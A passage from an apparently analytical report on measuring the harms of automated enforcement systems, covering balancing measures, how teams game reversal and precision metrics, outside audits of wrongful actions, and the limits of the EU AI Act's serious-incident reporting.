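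DORA finds that most fast software teams are also stable. But that finding compares different teams, and changing the threshold of a single detector still trades one kind of error for the other. Harvey reports in *DORA 2025* that AI makes teams faster but often less stable if their existing practices are weak.

DORA's model for estimating the return on AI includes a deduction for the harm that faster work causes. According to InfoQ (2026), the model's sample calculation subtracts $344,000 for downtime because it assumes that the share of failed changes rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. IBM's estimate of what AI saves in security doesn't appear to subtract anything for such harm.

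Hospitals use the term "balancing measure" for a figure that shows whether an improvement in one place is causing trouble in another. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *How to Improve* gives two examples. A hospital that takes patients off ventilators sooner after surgery should check that it isn't having to put more of them back on, and one that shortens hospital stays should check that readmissions aren't rising. Each check measures the harm that the improvement is most likely to cause, which for faster containment is locking out innocent people.

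Even in health care, balancing measures are used least. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Quality Improvement Project Measures Worksheet* notes that teams typically track one or two outcome measures and three to five process measures, but only sometimes one or two balancing measures.

### Gaming and outside audits

A measure that affects people's pay or budgets gives them a reason to manipulate it. Harvey warns that teams will manipulate any metric that managers turn into a target, and recommends choosing several metrics so that improving one tends to worsen another. The paired report follows this advice, but some of its figures are easier to manipulate than others.

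Reversals are the easiest. Suppose the invented firm's 500 errors stay the same and only the complaint form changes.

| Complaint process | Complaints | Upheld | Share of complaints upheld | Upheld complaints as a share of all actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long form, reply in a month | 40 | 30 | 75% | 0.6% |
| Present form | 150 | 90 | 60% | 1.8% |
| One click | 600 | 300 | 50% | 6% |

The firm that treats people best has ten times as many reversals as the one that treats them worst. Its reversal rate is lower here because people with weaker cases also complain, but the rate could just as easily rise if reviewers became more generous. Neither the number of reversals nor the reversal rate should be a target. Precision should be estimated from a random sample of all actions, which gives the same result whichever complaint form the firm uses, and complaints should serve mainly to put mistakes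 right.

Precision can mislead because a team can raise it by acting only when it is certain, by counting its response to one obvious attack as hundreds of correct actions, or by recording the reversal of a mistake as a courtesy. Benefits are just as easy to inflate, since nobody can observe an incident that didn't happen.

An outside auditor can catch much of this without repeating all the work. The firm's analysts investigated 400 actions and judged 360 correct, and an auditor could recheck 100 of those 360. If 4 proved wrongful, the analysts had probably missed about 14 in the whole sample, and the estimate for the year would rise from 500 to about 680. With so few rechecks, the true number of extra errors for the year could be anywhere from about 50 to 450, but the result would show that the analysts were too lenient.

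The auditor should draw the cases from the software's log, because a firm that chooses them can leave out embarrassing ones. The auditor should check the log too, since TikTok has given conflicting counts of its own actions. The auditor should also speak to some of the people affected, as investigators of refused unemployment benefits try to do.

The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Paying your own auditor is a conflict of interest, though it is common in financial accounting. A harder problem is that an auditor who uses the company's own definition of an error will approve a narrow definition as long as the company applies it consistently. The audit report should therefore include the definition alongside the result.

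### What the EU AI Act would record

The EU's AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, but its duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Serious incidents are those that lead, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

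Most of the systems in this report would probably fall outside the reporting duty. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include general content moderation, and it exempts software that detects financial fraud. Tools used purely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure either. The list does include systems that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits, but Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt followed fixed rules that people had written, and the Act's definition of AI may exclude such systems.

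Even a system within the Act's scope could do a great deal of harm without a reportable incident. Employees at the invented firm lost 3,990 hours of access because of its 500 errors, but no single error caused a death, serious damage or an irreversible disruption. The case of the employee who lost a year's health insurance might qualify, but only if an illness went untreated as a result and somebody traced it back to a two-hour lock. The fundamental rights category could cover more, such as a benefits system that wrongly refused people from one ethnic group more often than others. But somebody would have to look at thousands of decisions together to find such a pattern, and a duty to report individual incidents doesn't require that.

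The duty also falls mainly on the supplier, but it is usually the customer who learns that an action was wrongful. Both need to report yearly totals for small harms, including an estimate of wrongful actions based on a random sample.
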